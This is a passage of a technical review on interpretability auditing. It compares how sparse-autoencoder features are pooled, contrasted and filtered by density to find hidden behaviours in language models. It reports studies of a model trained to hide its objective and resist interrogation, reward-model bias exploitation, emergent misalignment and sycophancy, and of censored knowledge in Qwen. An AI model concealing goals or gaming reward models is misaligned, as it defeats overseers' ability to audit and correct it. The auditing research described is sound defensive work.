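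In the second test, the judge first read a 24-field summary of the turn, covering fields such as topic, tone and certainty, then chose which of two feature lists described it more completely. Turn-averaged features won 87.9% of their comparisons on average. That average is raised by the nested dictionary pooled by maximum, which lost almost every comparison. Turn-averaged features won 79.7% of comparisons against per-token features pooled by maximum.

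The judge's setup strongly affects these numbers. When the researchers supplied the opening words of Sonnet's answer, a common way to fix the output format, the turn-averaged win rate fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the rate was 82.7% with the opening words and 62.7% without. Turn-averaged features also scored slightly higher on a measure that doesn't use a judge, based on the similarity between labels and summary fields (0.663 against 0.647 for per-token sums). All of these tests depend on labels that Claude wrote. It read whole turns when labeling the turn-averaged dictionary, but read turns with individual tokens marked when labeling the per-token one, which may have steered it towards describing words.

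The tests don't show clearly whether summing activations or taking their maximum works better with an ordinary dictionary. The maximum did better in the pairwise comparisons (67.0% against 60.2%), but the sum did better on the similarity measure and when the judge ranked all the lists at once.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea to ordinary text in *Beyond Token Scale*, training dictionaries on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% responded to a concept rather than just a word or format, compared with 17.2% for a per-token dictionary. They also tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another. On passages that backtracked without words like "wait", the best chunk feature detected 66% and the per-token features under 5%. This test was hard for the per-token features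 by design, because the passages had been rewritten to remove the words that triggered those features.

Averages lose information that the model uses. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) replaced the internal vectors of one component of a robot-control model with SAE reconstructions. The robot completed 83.6% of its tasks with per-token reconstructions, down from 93.8%, and only 8.9% with one averaged reconstruction copied to every position.

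### Ranking features by persona

An appendix to the turn-averaging paper uses both dictionaries to rank features much as an audit would. Der and colleagues wanted to find the features behind three unwelcome personas (evil, hallucination and sycophancy). Following a method by Chen and colleagues, they wrote five pairs of system prompts per persona, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the persona and the other suppressing it, and had Qwen answer 20 questions under each prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how strongly each reply showed the persona, from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped replies that scored below 50 under an encouraging prompt or above 50 under a suppressing one.

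They averaged the reply's vectors before encoding for the turn-averaged dictionary, and encoded each token and summed for the per-token one. They then ranked features by a ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{average of } s_i \text{ over encouraged replies}}{\text{average of } s_i \text{ over suppressed replies}}$$

where $s_i$ is the pooled activation on one reply. They left out features with a density above 20% on held-out conversations, to get rid of generic ones. They repeated this for 240 milder traits from another study and printed the results for five. The top entries for the three personas and two of the traits were:

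| Persona or trait | First in the turn-averaged dictionary | Ratio | First in the per-token dictionary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Dismissive, insulting speech towards others | 326 | Jailbroken AI personas giving dangerous instructions | 203 |
| Hallucination | Declining to predict uncertain future events | 45 | Prepositions and conjunctions in fabricated factual narratives | 42 |
| Sycophancy | Friendly farewells and closing pleasantries | 76 | Harmful jailbroken AI producing offensive content | 86 |
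| Poetic | Creative poems, verses and rhymes | 610 | Poetic content in verse and rhyme | 462 |
| Concise | Mixed safety refusals and borderline harmful content | 138 | Compressed summaries and short descriptive phrases | 144 |

The method works best where the trait has its own vocabulary. All ten features on each poetic list concern verse or ornate writing. For sycophancy, relevant features appear on both lists but do not rank first. On the turn-averaged list, letters of praise rank second, flattery sixth and agreement with the user ninth. On the per-token list, validating phrases rank second and exclamation marks sixth. For hallucination, the top feature in the turn-averaged dictionary seems to represent the opposite of the trait, and a feature for confident errors in chemistry ranks eighth.

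One per-token feature for harmful jailbroken AI is in the top two for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The turn-averaged dictionary has a similar feature in all three lists. The most likely explanation is that these features respond to a model obeying any instruction to misbehave. If so, they would be useless for finding a model that flatters without being told to.

Some of the noise may come from the ratio. A feature that averages 0.1 on encouraged replies and 0.001 on suppressed ones has a ratio of 100, the same as a feature that averages 10 and 0.1. The published procedure has no minimum activation, so a feature that barely fires can outrank one that changes a lot. Der and colleagues acknowledge that some entries have no clear link to the persona, and they did not systematically compare the two dictionaries on this task.

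### Which rule suits which behaviour

The maximum is the natural choice for a behaviour that takes up a few tokens, such as a planted phrase or a single dangerous instruction in a long answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) switched its probes from a weighted average to a maximum because the average diluted harmful content that made up a small part of a long context. The highest windowed mean is better when the behaviour lasts a sentence, since a stray spike on one word affects it less.

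Flattery, hostility or a political slant usually affects the whole reply, so the mean is safer for these traits. It also seems to generalise better. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes trained on the average over response tokens were the most robust on unfamiliar data, and that using the final token was no more robust than using a random one. Neither rule is always best, though. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the maximum worked best for scoring texts on social and governance themes, and the final token worked best for environmental themes.

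Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off by changing only how they scored documents with a backtracking feature from a per-token dictionary. They replaced the feature's highest activation on any single token with its highest average activation over a 128-token chunk, and reset the detection threshold to match. With the new score, they detected 31 percentage points fewer of the real examples of backtracking, but correctly rejected 24 points more of the passages that contained the trigger words without any backtracking.

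Some behaviours, like being wrong or avoiding the question, are properties of the whole reply. If a per-token dictionary has no feature for such a property, no pooling rule will produce one, and it is worth training a dictionary on averaged activations. Der and colleagues trained theirs on four H100 GPUs, and each pass through the data took about an hour and a half. A 70-billion-parameter model would need more compute.

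An auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour looks like can't choose between these rules in advance. Feature 30277 in the auditing-game replication fires on scattered fragments of a reply, so it could rank below grammar features under a mean and below word detectors under a maximum. Producing both rankings takes almost no extra compute once the per-token activations exist, but two lists of 20 can give the auditor up to 40 features to read.

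## Comparing matched prompts, responses and models

Pooled activations show how much a feature fires, but not why. A feature for polite closing remarks, for example, will score equally well on flattering and honest replies. Contrasts are meant to remove such features. The auditor scores every feature in two conditions that ideally differ only in the behaviour of interest, then ranks the features by the difference between their two scores.

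### Building a matched pair

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model flatters users who claim expertise. In one prompt, the user asks for feedback on a poem and mentions teaching literature. The second prompt is identical except that the user teaches swimming. Features for rhyme or for giving feedback should score about the same on both. Features for literature and swimming will score differently, and the auditor can't tell them from a feature for flattery with only one pair.

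More pairs solve part of this. For pair $p$, let $a_{i,p}$ be the pooled activation of feature $i$ in the condition with the behaviour, and $b_{i,p}$ its activation in the condition without it. The gap has three parts:

$$a_{i,p} - b_{i,p} = \beta_i + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{i,p}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the effect of the behaviour, $\varepsilon_{i,p}$ is the variation specific to pair $p$, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of anything else that differs in the same way in every pair. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the $\varepsilon$ term but does not change $\gamma_i$. If the auditor varies the professions, the effects of literature and swimming average out. But if every expert prompt contains the word "professor", a feature for that word stays on the list no matter how many pairs the auditor runs.

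The model must also actually behave differently in the two cases. If it flatters both users, $\beta$ is zero. Der and colleagues guarded against this in their persona ranking by dropping replies that a judge scored on the wrong side of a threshold.

An auditor can vary the prompt, the reply or the model:

| What differs | What stays fixed | What is mixed in with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model, and as much wording as the auditor can match | The changed words, and their effect on the length and format of the reply |
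| The reply | The model and the prompt | The wording, length and tone of the replies |
| The model, on the same text | Every token | Everything else that training changed |

### Scoring the gap

For $n$ pairs, write $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ for the average activations of feature $i$ in the two conditions, and $s_{a,i}$ and $s_{b,i}$ for their standard deviations. The usual scores are

$$\text{difference}_i = \bar a_i - \bar b_i \qquad \text{ratio}_i = \frac{\bar a_i}{\bar b_i}$$

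$$\text{standardised difference}_i = \frac{\bar a_i - \bar b_i}{\sqrt{(s_{a,i}^2 + s_{b,i}^2)/2}}$$

$$\text{firing-rate difference}_i = \frac{\#\{p : a_{i,p} > 0\} - \#\{p : b_{i,p} > 0\}}{n}$$

$$\text{AUROC}_i = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\Big[\mathbf{1}(a_{i,p} > b_{i,q}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(a_{i,p} = b_{i,q})\Big]$$

The standardised difference is also called Cohen's d. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random example with the behaviour has a higher activation than a random example without it, counting ties as half. A feature that doesn't help distinguish the two groups scores 0.5.

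These scores can rank the same features very differently. A feature that averages 5.0 in one condition and 4.0 in the other has a difference of 1.0 and a ratio of 1.25. A feature that averages 0.30 and 0.01 has a difference of only 0.29 but a ratio of 30. The table gives these two features plausible spreads and adds a third whose activation changes very little between conditions, but very consistently.

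| | Feature P | Feature Q | Feature R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 5.0 and 4.0 | 0.30 and 0.01 | 1.10 and 1.00 |
| Pattern | Fires on every reply, standard deviation 1.0 | Fires at 3.0 on 10% of replies with the behaviour, at 1.0 on 1% without | Fires on every reply, standard deviation 0.05 |
| Difference | **1.0** | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 1.25 | **30** | 1.1 |
| Standardised difference | 1.0 | 0.45 | **2.0** |
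| Firing-rate difference | 0 | **9 points** | 0 |
| AUROC (bell-shaped P and R) | 0.76 | 0.55 | **0.92** |

A plain difference favours features whose activations are generally large. AUROC and the standardised difference favour features that separate the conditions reliably, so they suit a behaviour that appears in nearly every example. If only a tenth of the prompts trigger the behaviour, both measures rank the relevant feature low, so the ratio or the firing rate is a better choice.

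The ratio can rank features highly even when they barely fire, as the persona rankings suggested. A common fix is to add a small constant to both averages, but the ranking then depends heavily on the constant. Adding 0.1 cuts Q's ratio from 30 to 3.6 and hardly changes P's.

### Concealment against confession

The LessWrong study of concealment compares 3,573 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply hides the trained objective of the replication's Llama model and the other admits it. 43 features passed the Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The code cuts each reply off at 512 tokens and averages the vectors at layer 50 before encoding them.

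Feature 6725 fires on boilerplate such as "I'm designed to be a helpful assistant", and feature 53054 fires on replies that praise the question and then drift away from it.

The study ran three controls. Averaging over the whole conversation instead of the reply made the effect disappear. The concealment features showed no difference (p above 0.5) on about 57,000 pairs in which one reply exploits a reward-model bias and the other doesn't. When the original Llama processed the same concealing and confessing replies, some features still separated them and others didn't.

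The main problem is that the code feeds in only the text of the reply, without a preceding question or a chat template. The study therefore records the features while the model is processing a paragraph, not while it is hiding something. A feature for stock phrases about being an AI would separate the two sets of paragraphs just as well as a feature for concealment, and the descriptions of features 6725 and 53054 fit stock phrases.

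The study concludes from its whole-conversation control that the signal is local to the reply, but dilution would give the same result. If the reply makes up a tenth of the conversation, the rest is identical in both members of the pair, so averaging over the whole conversation shrinks the gap between their vectors to about a tenth. An informative control would give the model the whole conversation but average over only the reply tokens. The pairs about exploiting biases do rule out features that respond to any reply that training preferred. They are weaker evidence against the wording explanation, because answers about recipes or code are unlikely to describe the assistant anyway.

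The statistics also have some flaws, of uneven importance:

- The text reports paired tests, but the code uses independent ones. This probably cost the study some features. When two replies to the same prompt tend to have similar activations, an independent test is the more conservative of the two.
- The list of features past the threshold includes feature 4028, whose p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶ is about six times too high.
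- The text describes all 43 features as stronger in concealment, but the code counts differences in either direction.
- Only 54 features had p-values below 0.001. Chance alone should produce about 65 from 65,536 working tests, so most features were probably zero in every averaged vector, and the correction was much stricter than it needed to be.
- If the tokeniser added its usual beginning-of-text marker, the average includes that position, where Llama models tend to have massive activations. The marker then weighs twice as much in a 50-token reply as in a 100-token one, and features could differ simply because confessions and concealments differ in length.

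With this many pairs, a tiny effect can pass a strict threshold. The published p-values imply a standardised difference of about 0.27 for feature 6725 and about 0.15 for feature 53054, although the mean difference for 53054 is about three times as large (0.0398 against 0.0122). An auditor could infer little about a single reply from either feature.

The comparison with the original Llama is the most useful part because both models process exactly the same words, so wording alone can't explain a gap that appears in only one of them. A follow-up by the same author extended the comparison to the three stages of the replication's training, for four features. The table combines both sets of results and shows the average activation on concealing replies minus the average on confessing ones.

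| Feature | Original Llama | After synthetic documents | After training to exploit biases | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The follow-up concludes that the deflection features, 53054 and 6725, emerge only when the model learns to resist interrogation. That fits 6725 well but not 53054, which already separated the replies in the original Llama at half its final strength, lost that separation after the first stage and later regained it. The follow-up interprets the early peak in 33404 as a crude "hide this" signal, but at that stage the model had only been trained on documents about reward models, not to hide anything.

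Even in the clearest case, feature 6725 might activate more strongly on the concealing replies because the text is familiar, rather than because it represents concealment. The pairs appear to be the ones used to train the model to conceal, so the final model had been rewarded for producing these replies. Measuring the feature on concealing replies from new interrogations, with the whole conversation included, would distinguish the two explanations.

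### Direct answers against step-by-step reasoning

The same difficulty affects contrasts between prompts, even careful ones. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features behind step-by-step reasoning. They gave six models 1,000 grade-school maths problems under two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for reasoning in steps. They measured feature activations at the first step of generation and ranked the features by the absolute difference in mean activation between the prompts. Using the average or maximum over the whole reply gave consistently worse results, which they attribute to the signal appearing early and then fading.

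They then steered with the candidates from the contrast one at a time and found that some can start a chain of reasoning. In Llama 3.3 70B, using the same Goodfire dictionary as the audits, they added feature 13709 at the first step only. Accuracy under the direct prompt rose from 46.7% to 88.8%, compared with 96.1% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. The steered answers were about a fifth as long as the step-by-step answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, feature 8629 raised accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, while random active features averaged 26.1%.

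It is less clear what those features respond to, because several differences between the prompts contribute to $\gamma$. The direct prompt describes the model as "a helpful assistant". The step-by-step prompt describes it as "a logical reasoning assistant", gives a numbered plan and specifies the form of the last sentence.

He et al. tested in two ways whether feature 8629 was responding to the prompt's wording. Other prompts, such as "Think carefully before answering", also activated it, sometimes more strongly. A prompt that asked for "First" and "Next" but no actual reasoning activated it even less than the direct prompt did. This is good evidence that the feature isn't responding to those two words. But the alternative prompts all kept the instruction about the last sentence, which the direct prompt lacks, and both prompts that barely activated the feature included an instruction to answer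 "directly". A feature that responds to either of those instructions would produce the same pattern.

A broader test gives more reason to be cautious about features selected by contrast. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested such features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning activated 45% to 90% of them. For the remaining features, a language model could write text without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

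Scores also disagree on a real feature, 8629, which would rank near the top by ratio but probably far down by AUROC. On 200 maths problems, its peak activation over the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 under the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 under the direct one, a ratio of 10. The correlation between activation and prompt type was only 0.14, equivalent to a standardised difference of about 0.3. Activations under the step-by-step prompt had a standard deviation of 0.41, so with an average of 0.10 the feature must be at or near zero on most of those answers. Adding the feature can trigger reasoning, but this is very unlikely to be how the prompt usually does it.

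The shortlist also depends on which problems are used. When the team repeated the search with two other sets of reasoning problems, each new list shared only about four or five features with the top 25 from the maths problems.

### The same prompts before and after training

Comparing models has produced the best-known results, mostly on emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. One such model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

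In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 2.1 million features to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens except the system message, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They then averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and ranked the features by the result. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, kept the 40 that most affected its misalignment, adjusted the steering strength for each, and narrowed the list to 10.

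The strongest of the ten is feature 10, labeled the "toxic persona". It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play one. Several others concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

The 44 prompts gave this ranking an advantage, because somebody had already chosen them to reveal the behaviour. So the team repeated it with 100 examples from each model's own fine-tuning data:

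| Feature | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

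Four of the ten features rank in the top 100 with both sets of prompts, which is impressive given that the list was drawn from 2.1 million. But an auditor who read only the top 20 would have found one of them with the first set and none with the second. Sorting by the rise in activation greatly narrowed the search, and steering was then used to identify the relevant features. However, steering requires a way to score the behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't yet know what the behaviour is won't have one.

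Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively straightforward. They knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could detect it easily, and only a short fine-tuning run separated the two models.

Ranking features by how much their activation increases also misses those whose activation falls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several concern giving advice or answering questions. Restoring the feature that fell most, labeled "assistant persona" in the post, reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, steering the original model against many of these features did little to make it malicious, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but losing them doesn't seem to be enough to cause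 it.

The assistant persona feature fires most strongly on the last token of the assistant tag, and no other feature in the dictionary fires as strongly there. Ranking features by raw activation at that token would therefore put it first even in a normal GPT-4o, where it looks like the clutter that auditors want to remove. Its drop in activation after fine-tuning is more informative, but an auditor can see this only by comparing the models before and after fine-tuning and checking the largest decreases as well as the largest increases.

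To interpret this feature, OpenAI also had the model answer the same questions once as the assistant and once as the user. The feature ranked ninth among those more active in the assistant's answers. Because the wording of the answers could also differ, this comparison alone would be weak evidence for an assistant persona, but it agrees with the feature's activation on the tag and with the steering results.

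### Comparing a shift with feature directions

The persona study of open-weight models, done before its authors knew of OpenAI's work, measured change differently. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* scored each feature by the cosine similarity between its direction and the shift in the average vector at the last template token:

$$r_i = \frac{(\bar x^{\text{tuned}} - \bar x^{\text{untuned}}) \cdot W_{\text{dec},i}}{\lVert \bar x^{\text{tuned}} - \bar x^{\text{untuned}} \rVert_2 \;\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2}$$

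This method doesn't use the encoder, so it can detect a small, constant shift that leaves a feature below its threshold on every prompt. Comparing feature activations would miss such a shift. But the method can also give a high rank to a feature that never fires, because its direction resembles that of another feature that does.

The study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice and inspected the top 200 of 131,072 features for each. In Llama, the ten features it selected as relevant include one for jailbreaks that ask for an evil assistant and one for psychological manipulation. The ten features' similarities to the shift range from 0.079 to 0.134, well above chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Even the largest accounts for less than 2% of the shift's squared length. Deleting all ten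 features from the layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

The shortlist was fairly stable across three fine-tuning runs per model. For Llama, 145 of the top 200 features recurred in all three runs, including all ten selected features. For Qwen, 158 recurred, but only five of the ten selected features did.

The selected features rose more in the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice than in a control model fine-tuned on good medical advice, but many of them also rose in the control, which surprised the authors. A comparison with the untuned model alone can't separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of any further training on medical questions.

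### Using an aligned twin as the baseline

The natural remedy is to compare two fine-tuned models with each other. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on medical, legal or security questions, using subtly harmful answers for one model and good answers for the other. They used four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and ran both models in each pair on the 44 prompts that OpenAI had used. Any effects of medical training that don't depend on the quality of the advice should then cancel out.

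Most of the 200 features that rose most, and of the 200 that fell most, had no obvious connection to alignment. They concerned conversation structure, particular tokens or the format of the prompt. In all four models, though, the rising features also included some for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and the falling features included some for refusal, empathy and assistant identity. The earlier open-weight study had also reported three of the four Llama features that could induce misalignment, even though the two studies used different scoring methods and baselines.

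The team picked about 30 features per model by reading their labels, and roughly a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. Steering the strongest, a harmful jailbreak persona feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

A feature's position in the ranking did not correlate with its effect under steering, but its label was more informative. In the three models with a comparison, features that the team chose by label reached average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, while random features from the same top 200 reached at most 0.2%. The contrast put the causal features in the top 200, and the team, which knew it was looking for misalignment, identified them by their labels. The ranking would not have helped an auditor without a target decide which of the 200 features to examine first.

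An aligned twin is also hard to get outside a laboratory. To train one, an auditor needs the original model and a good guess at the topic of the fine-tuning data, and an outsider auditing a commercial chatbot usually has neither.

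## Filtering by how often a feature fires

An auditor without an untuned model or comparison prompts can still discount generic features by checking each feature's density, which is how often it fires in ordinary text. One pass over a few million tokens measures density for every feature in a dictionary, and Neuronpedia already publishes it for the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

### Why raw activation favours dense features

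Let $a_i$ be the average activation of feature $i$ on the tokens an auditor reads, and $\mu_i$ its average on a reference corpus. If the feature has density $d_i$ and an average strength of $m_i$ when it fires, then

$$a_i = \mu_i + \delta_i \qquad \mu_i = d_i\, m_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is how much the audit prompts raise or lower it. A feature that fires at 4.0 on half of all tokens has a $\mu$ of 2.0. A feature that fires at 4.0 on one token in 2,000 has a $\mu$ of 0.002. To draw level, the rare feature would have to fire at its usual strength on half of the tokens the auditor reads. Few features do that, so the top of a raw ranking looks much the same whatever the auditor asks the model.

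A feature that fires on half of all tokens is about 270 times denser than the average feature in Goodfire's Llama dictionary. The densities in a dictionary add up to the average number of features active per token, which is 121 in this one. Dividing that by the dictionary's 65,536 features gives an average density of 0.18%.

### Hard cut-offs

The simplest remedy is to drop every feature whose firing rate falls outside a chosen range. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) did this in *ContextBench*, a test of methods for writing text that activates a chosen feature. They picked 205 features by hand from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and discarded any that fired on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%, to avoid "always-on or never-on" features whose results would be hard to interpret. They used these limits to choose test items, and nobody has shown that the same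 limits suit ranking features for an audit.

The upper limit removes features that fire on almost any kind of text, but it leaves many uninteresting ones. Graham and colleagues' examples for the densest group they kept include detectors for the word "I" and for numerals.

The lower limit removes dead features and those that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens. Labels for rare features are based on very little text, which is a good reason to keep these features out of a benchmark. The limit is riskier in an audit because it could remove a feature for a secret trigger phrase, which should almost never fire in ordinary text. If a rare feature fires on the audit prompts, its rarity is a reason to look at it. Keeping rare features and treating their labels as unreliable would be safer.

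A sensible limit also depends on the size of the dictionary. With the same number of active features per token, a dictionary eight times larger has one-eighth the average density. Graham and colleagues allowed for this when they sorted the surviving features into bands. In the Gemma dictionary of 16,384 features, "low" density meant below 0.1% and "high" meant above 0.5%. In the Llama dictionary of 131,072, the boundaries were 0.012% and 0.061%. But they give only one pair of outer limits for both dictionaries, and the 2% cap is much looser for the larger one. Other researchers have chosen very different caps, such as the 20% that Der and colleagues used in their persona rankings.

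### A penalty borrowed from document search

A cut-off treats nearly identical features very differently. With a cap of 2%, a feature that fires on 2.1% of tokens is dropped however strongly the audit prompts activate it, while one that fires on 1.9% keeps its full score. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which tested whether an AI auditor could extract secrets from models trained to keep them, used a gradual penalty instead.

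The penalty comes from TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way to score how well a word characterises a document. Karen Spärck Jones proposed the inverse-frequency part in 1972. If a collection has $N$ documents and $n_w$ of them contain the word $w$, the score for document $D$ is

$$\text{score}(w, D) = (\text{frequency of } w \text{ in } D) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

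A word like "the" appears in every document, so $N/n_w$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the word scores 0 however often it occurs. A word that appears in one document in a thousand gets a weight of 6.9 with natural logarithms.

To apply this to an SAE, replace the word with a feature and the document with the set $S$ of tokens that the auditor reads. Average activation over $S$ takes the place of the word's frequency. The share of documents containing the word, $n_w/N$, becomes the feature's density $d_i$:

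$$\text{score}_i = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} f_{i,t}\right) \log\frac{1}{d_i}$$

Suppose one feature averages 2.0 on the chosen tokens and has a density of 0.2. Its weight is $\ln 5 = 1.6$, so it scores 3.2. Another averages 0.8 but has a density of 0.0005, so its weight is $\ln 2000 = 7.6$ and it scores 6.1. The penalty moves the second feature ahead of the first, reversing their order in the raw ranking. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, since changing it multiplies every score by the same constant.

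The logarithm keeps the penalty moderate. If the auditor divided by density instead, a feature that fires on one in a million tokens would get 200,000 times the weight of one that fires on a fifth of them, and the shortlist would consist of the rarest features that activated at all. With the logarithm, the ratio is about 8.6.

| Density | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
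| Weight | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The weight rises more than twentyfold as density falls from 90% to 10%, but only threefold as density falls from 1% to 0.0001%. The penalty is therefore effective at demoting features that fire almost everywhere, but has less effect on how the rest are ranked.

It has some weaknesses that a cut-off doesn't:

- A strong enough activation overcomes it. A feature that averages 20 at a density of 50% scores 13.9, more than twice as much as the rare feature in the example. Features that rebuild massive activations could get through this way.
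- It can promote very weak features. One that averages 0.5 and fires once in a million tokens scores 6.9, again more than the rare feature in the example. In its Llama experiment, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* also dropped features with activations below 3, which guards against this.
- A feature that never fires in the reference corpus has a density of zero and an infinite weight. The auditor has to set a floor, for instance by treating the feature as if it had fired once.

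Density also differs from the document frequency used in TF-IDF because it counts tokens rather than documents. Suppose a million tokens of text are split into 5,000 documents of 200 tokens each, and two features each fire in 50 of the documents. If one fires on a single token in each of the 50, its density is 0.005% and its weight is 9.9. If the other fires on every token in them, its density is 1% and its weight is 4.6. Counting documents would give both a weight of 4.6. Counting tokens therefore gives single-word detectors more weight than features for tone, topic or attitude, which are often the ones an auditor wants. On this arithmetic alone, an auditor looking for behaviour that lasts a whole reply would do better to count the share of replies in which a feature fires.

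### Subtracting the usual activation

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, modified the score by first subtracting each feature's average on the reference corpus:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \big(f_{i,t} - \mu_i\big)\right) \log\frac{1}{d_i}$$

The bracketed term is now $\delta_i$, the part of the activation due to the audit prompts. The table compares the scores for three hypothetical features. J and K have the same density and the same activation on the chosen tokens, but J is no more active on those tokens than in ordinary text.

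| | Feature J | Feature K | Feature L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the chosen tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Density | 20% | 20% | 0.05% |
| Average on the reference corpus | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Raw ranking | **2.0** | **2.0** | 0.8 |
| Raw ranking with a 2% cap | Dropped | Dropped | **0.8** |
| Penalised score | 3.2 | 3.2 | **6.1** |
| Penalised score after subtraction | 0 | 2.9 | **6.1** |

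Subtraction hardly affects rare features, because their averages are close to zero. It mainly separates dense features that respond to the prompts from dense features that are always on, which a density cap can't do.

Casademunt and colleagues kept every feature with a score above 0. Since $\log(1/d_i)$ is positive for any feature that doesn't always fire, the sign of the score depends only on whether the feature is more active than usual. Density therefore affects the order of the list but not which features are on it.

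This rule keeps almost every feature that fires. If a feature fires once in 20 tokens at its usual strength, its average over those tokens is one-twentieth of that strength. That exceeds its average on the reference corpus as long as its density is below 5%, as it is for nearly every feature in a typical dictionary. With 160 features active per token, as in Casademunt and colleagues' dictionary, the list could easily run to hundreds of features, so an auditor would still need to read from the top and choose where to stop.

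### Looking for censored knowledge in Qwen

Casademunt and colleagues devised this score to look for facts that a model has learned but doesn't state. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misreport politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the persecution of the Falun Gong religious movement. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally give correct ones, which shows that they have learned the facts. They are a more natural test than a model organism because nobody built them to be audited.

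The study tested two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics. Most of the study concerns other methods, such as writing the start of the model's answer, and an appendix describes the SAE work.

The researchers worried that an SAE could end up as a search engine for its own data. If a feature's label comes from news reports about Tiananmen, an auditor who reads the label learns what the reports say, whether or not the model knows it. They took these steps to make the test realistic:

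1. They used dictionaries of about 65,000 features, trained on 500 million tokens from the model's middle layer. The text was 90% FineWeb and 10% LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and they added nothing about the censored topics.
2. They wrote the labels from 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, after filtering out passages with keywords related to the topics.
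3. For each question, they read features on the assistant's control tokens and on a prefilled opening that restates the question as the start of an answer. A question about Hong Kong's role in supporting activists after 1989 gave the opening "The role that Hong Kong played in supporting activists after 1989".
4. They measured each feature's density and average activation on 5 million tokens of the Pile, and applied the score above.

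The paper shows three of the resulting features. One is about distributing leaflets and fired on a question about how Falun Gong practitioners outside China organise protests and awareness campaigns. Practitioners often hand out leaflets, so the feature may reflect information about them stored in the model. The other two are about protests and fired on a question about common symbols used to remember June 4, 1989.

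The protest features are better evidence than the leaflet features, because the question about June 4 doesn't mention a protest, so the model must have connected the date with one. The leaflet question mentions protests and awareness campaigns, and the prefilled opening probably repeats those words. A leaflet feature might fire on any sentence about an awareness campaign, including one about recycling. Asking the same question about another group would have tested this.

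In both cases the auditor has to supply missing information. "Distributing leaflets" suggests Falun Gong only if the auditor already knows about the leaflets, and learning that June 4 involved a protest tells the auditor little about what happened there. The appendix offers these as examples and reports no success rate, so it doesn't show how often the score ranks a useful feature near the top or how many irrelevant features rank alongside it.

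### Why the reference corpus matters

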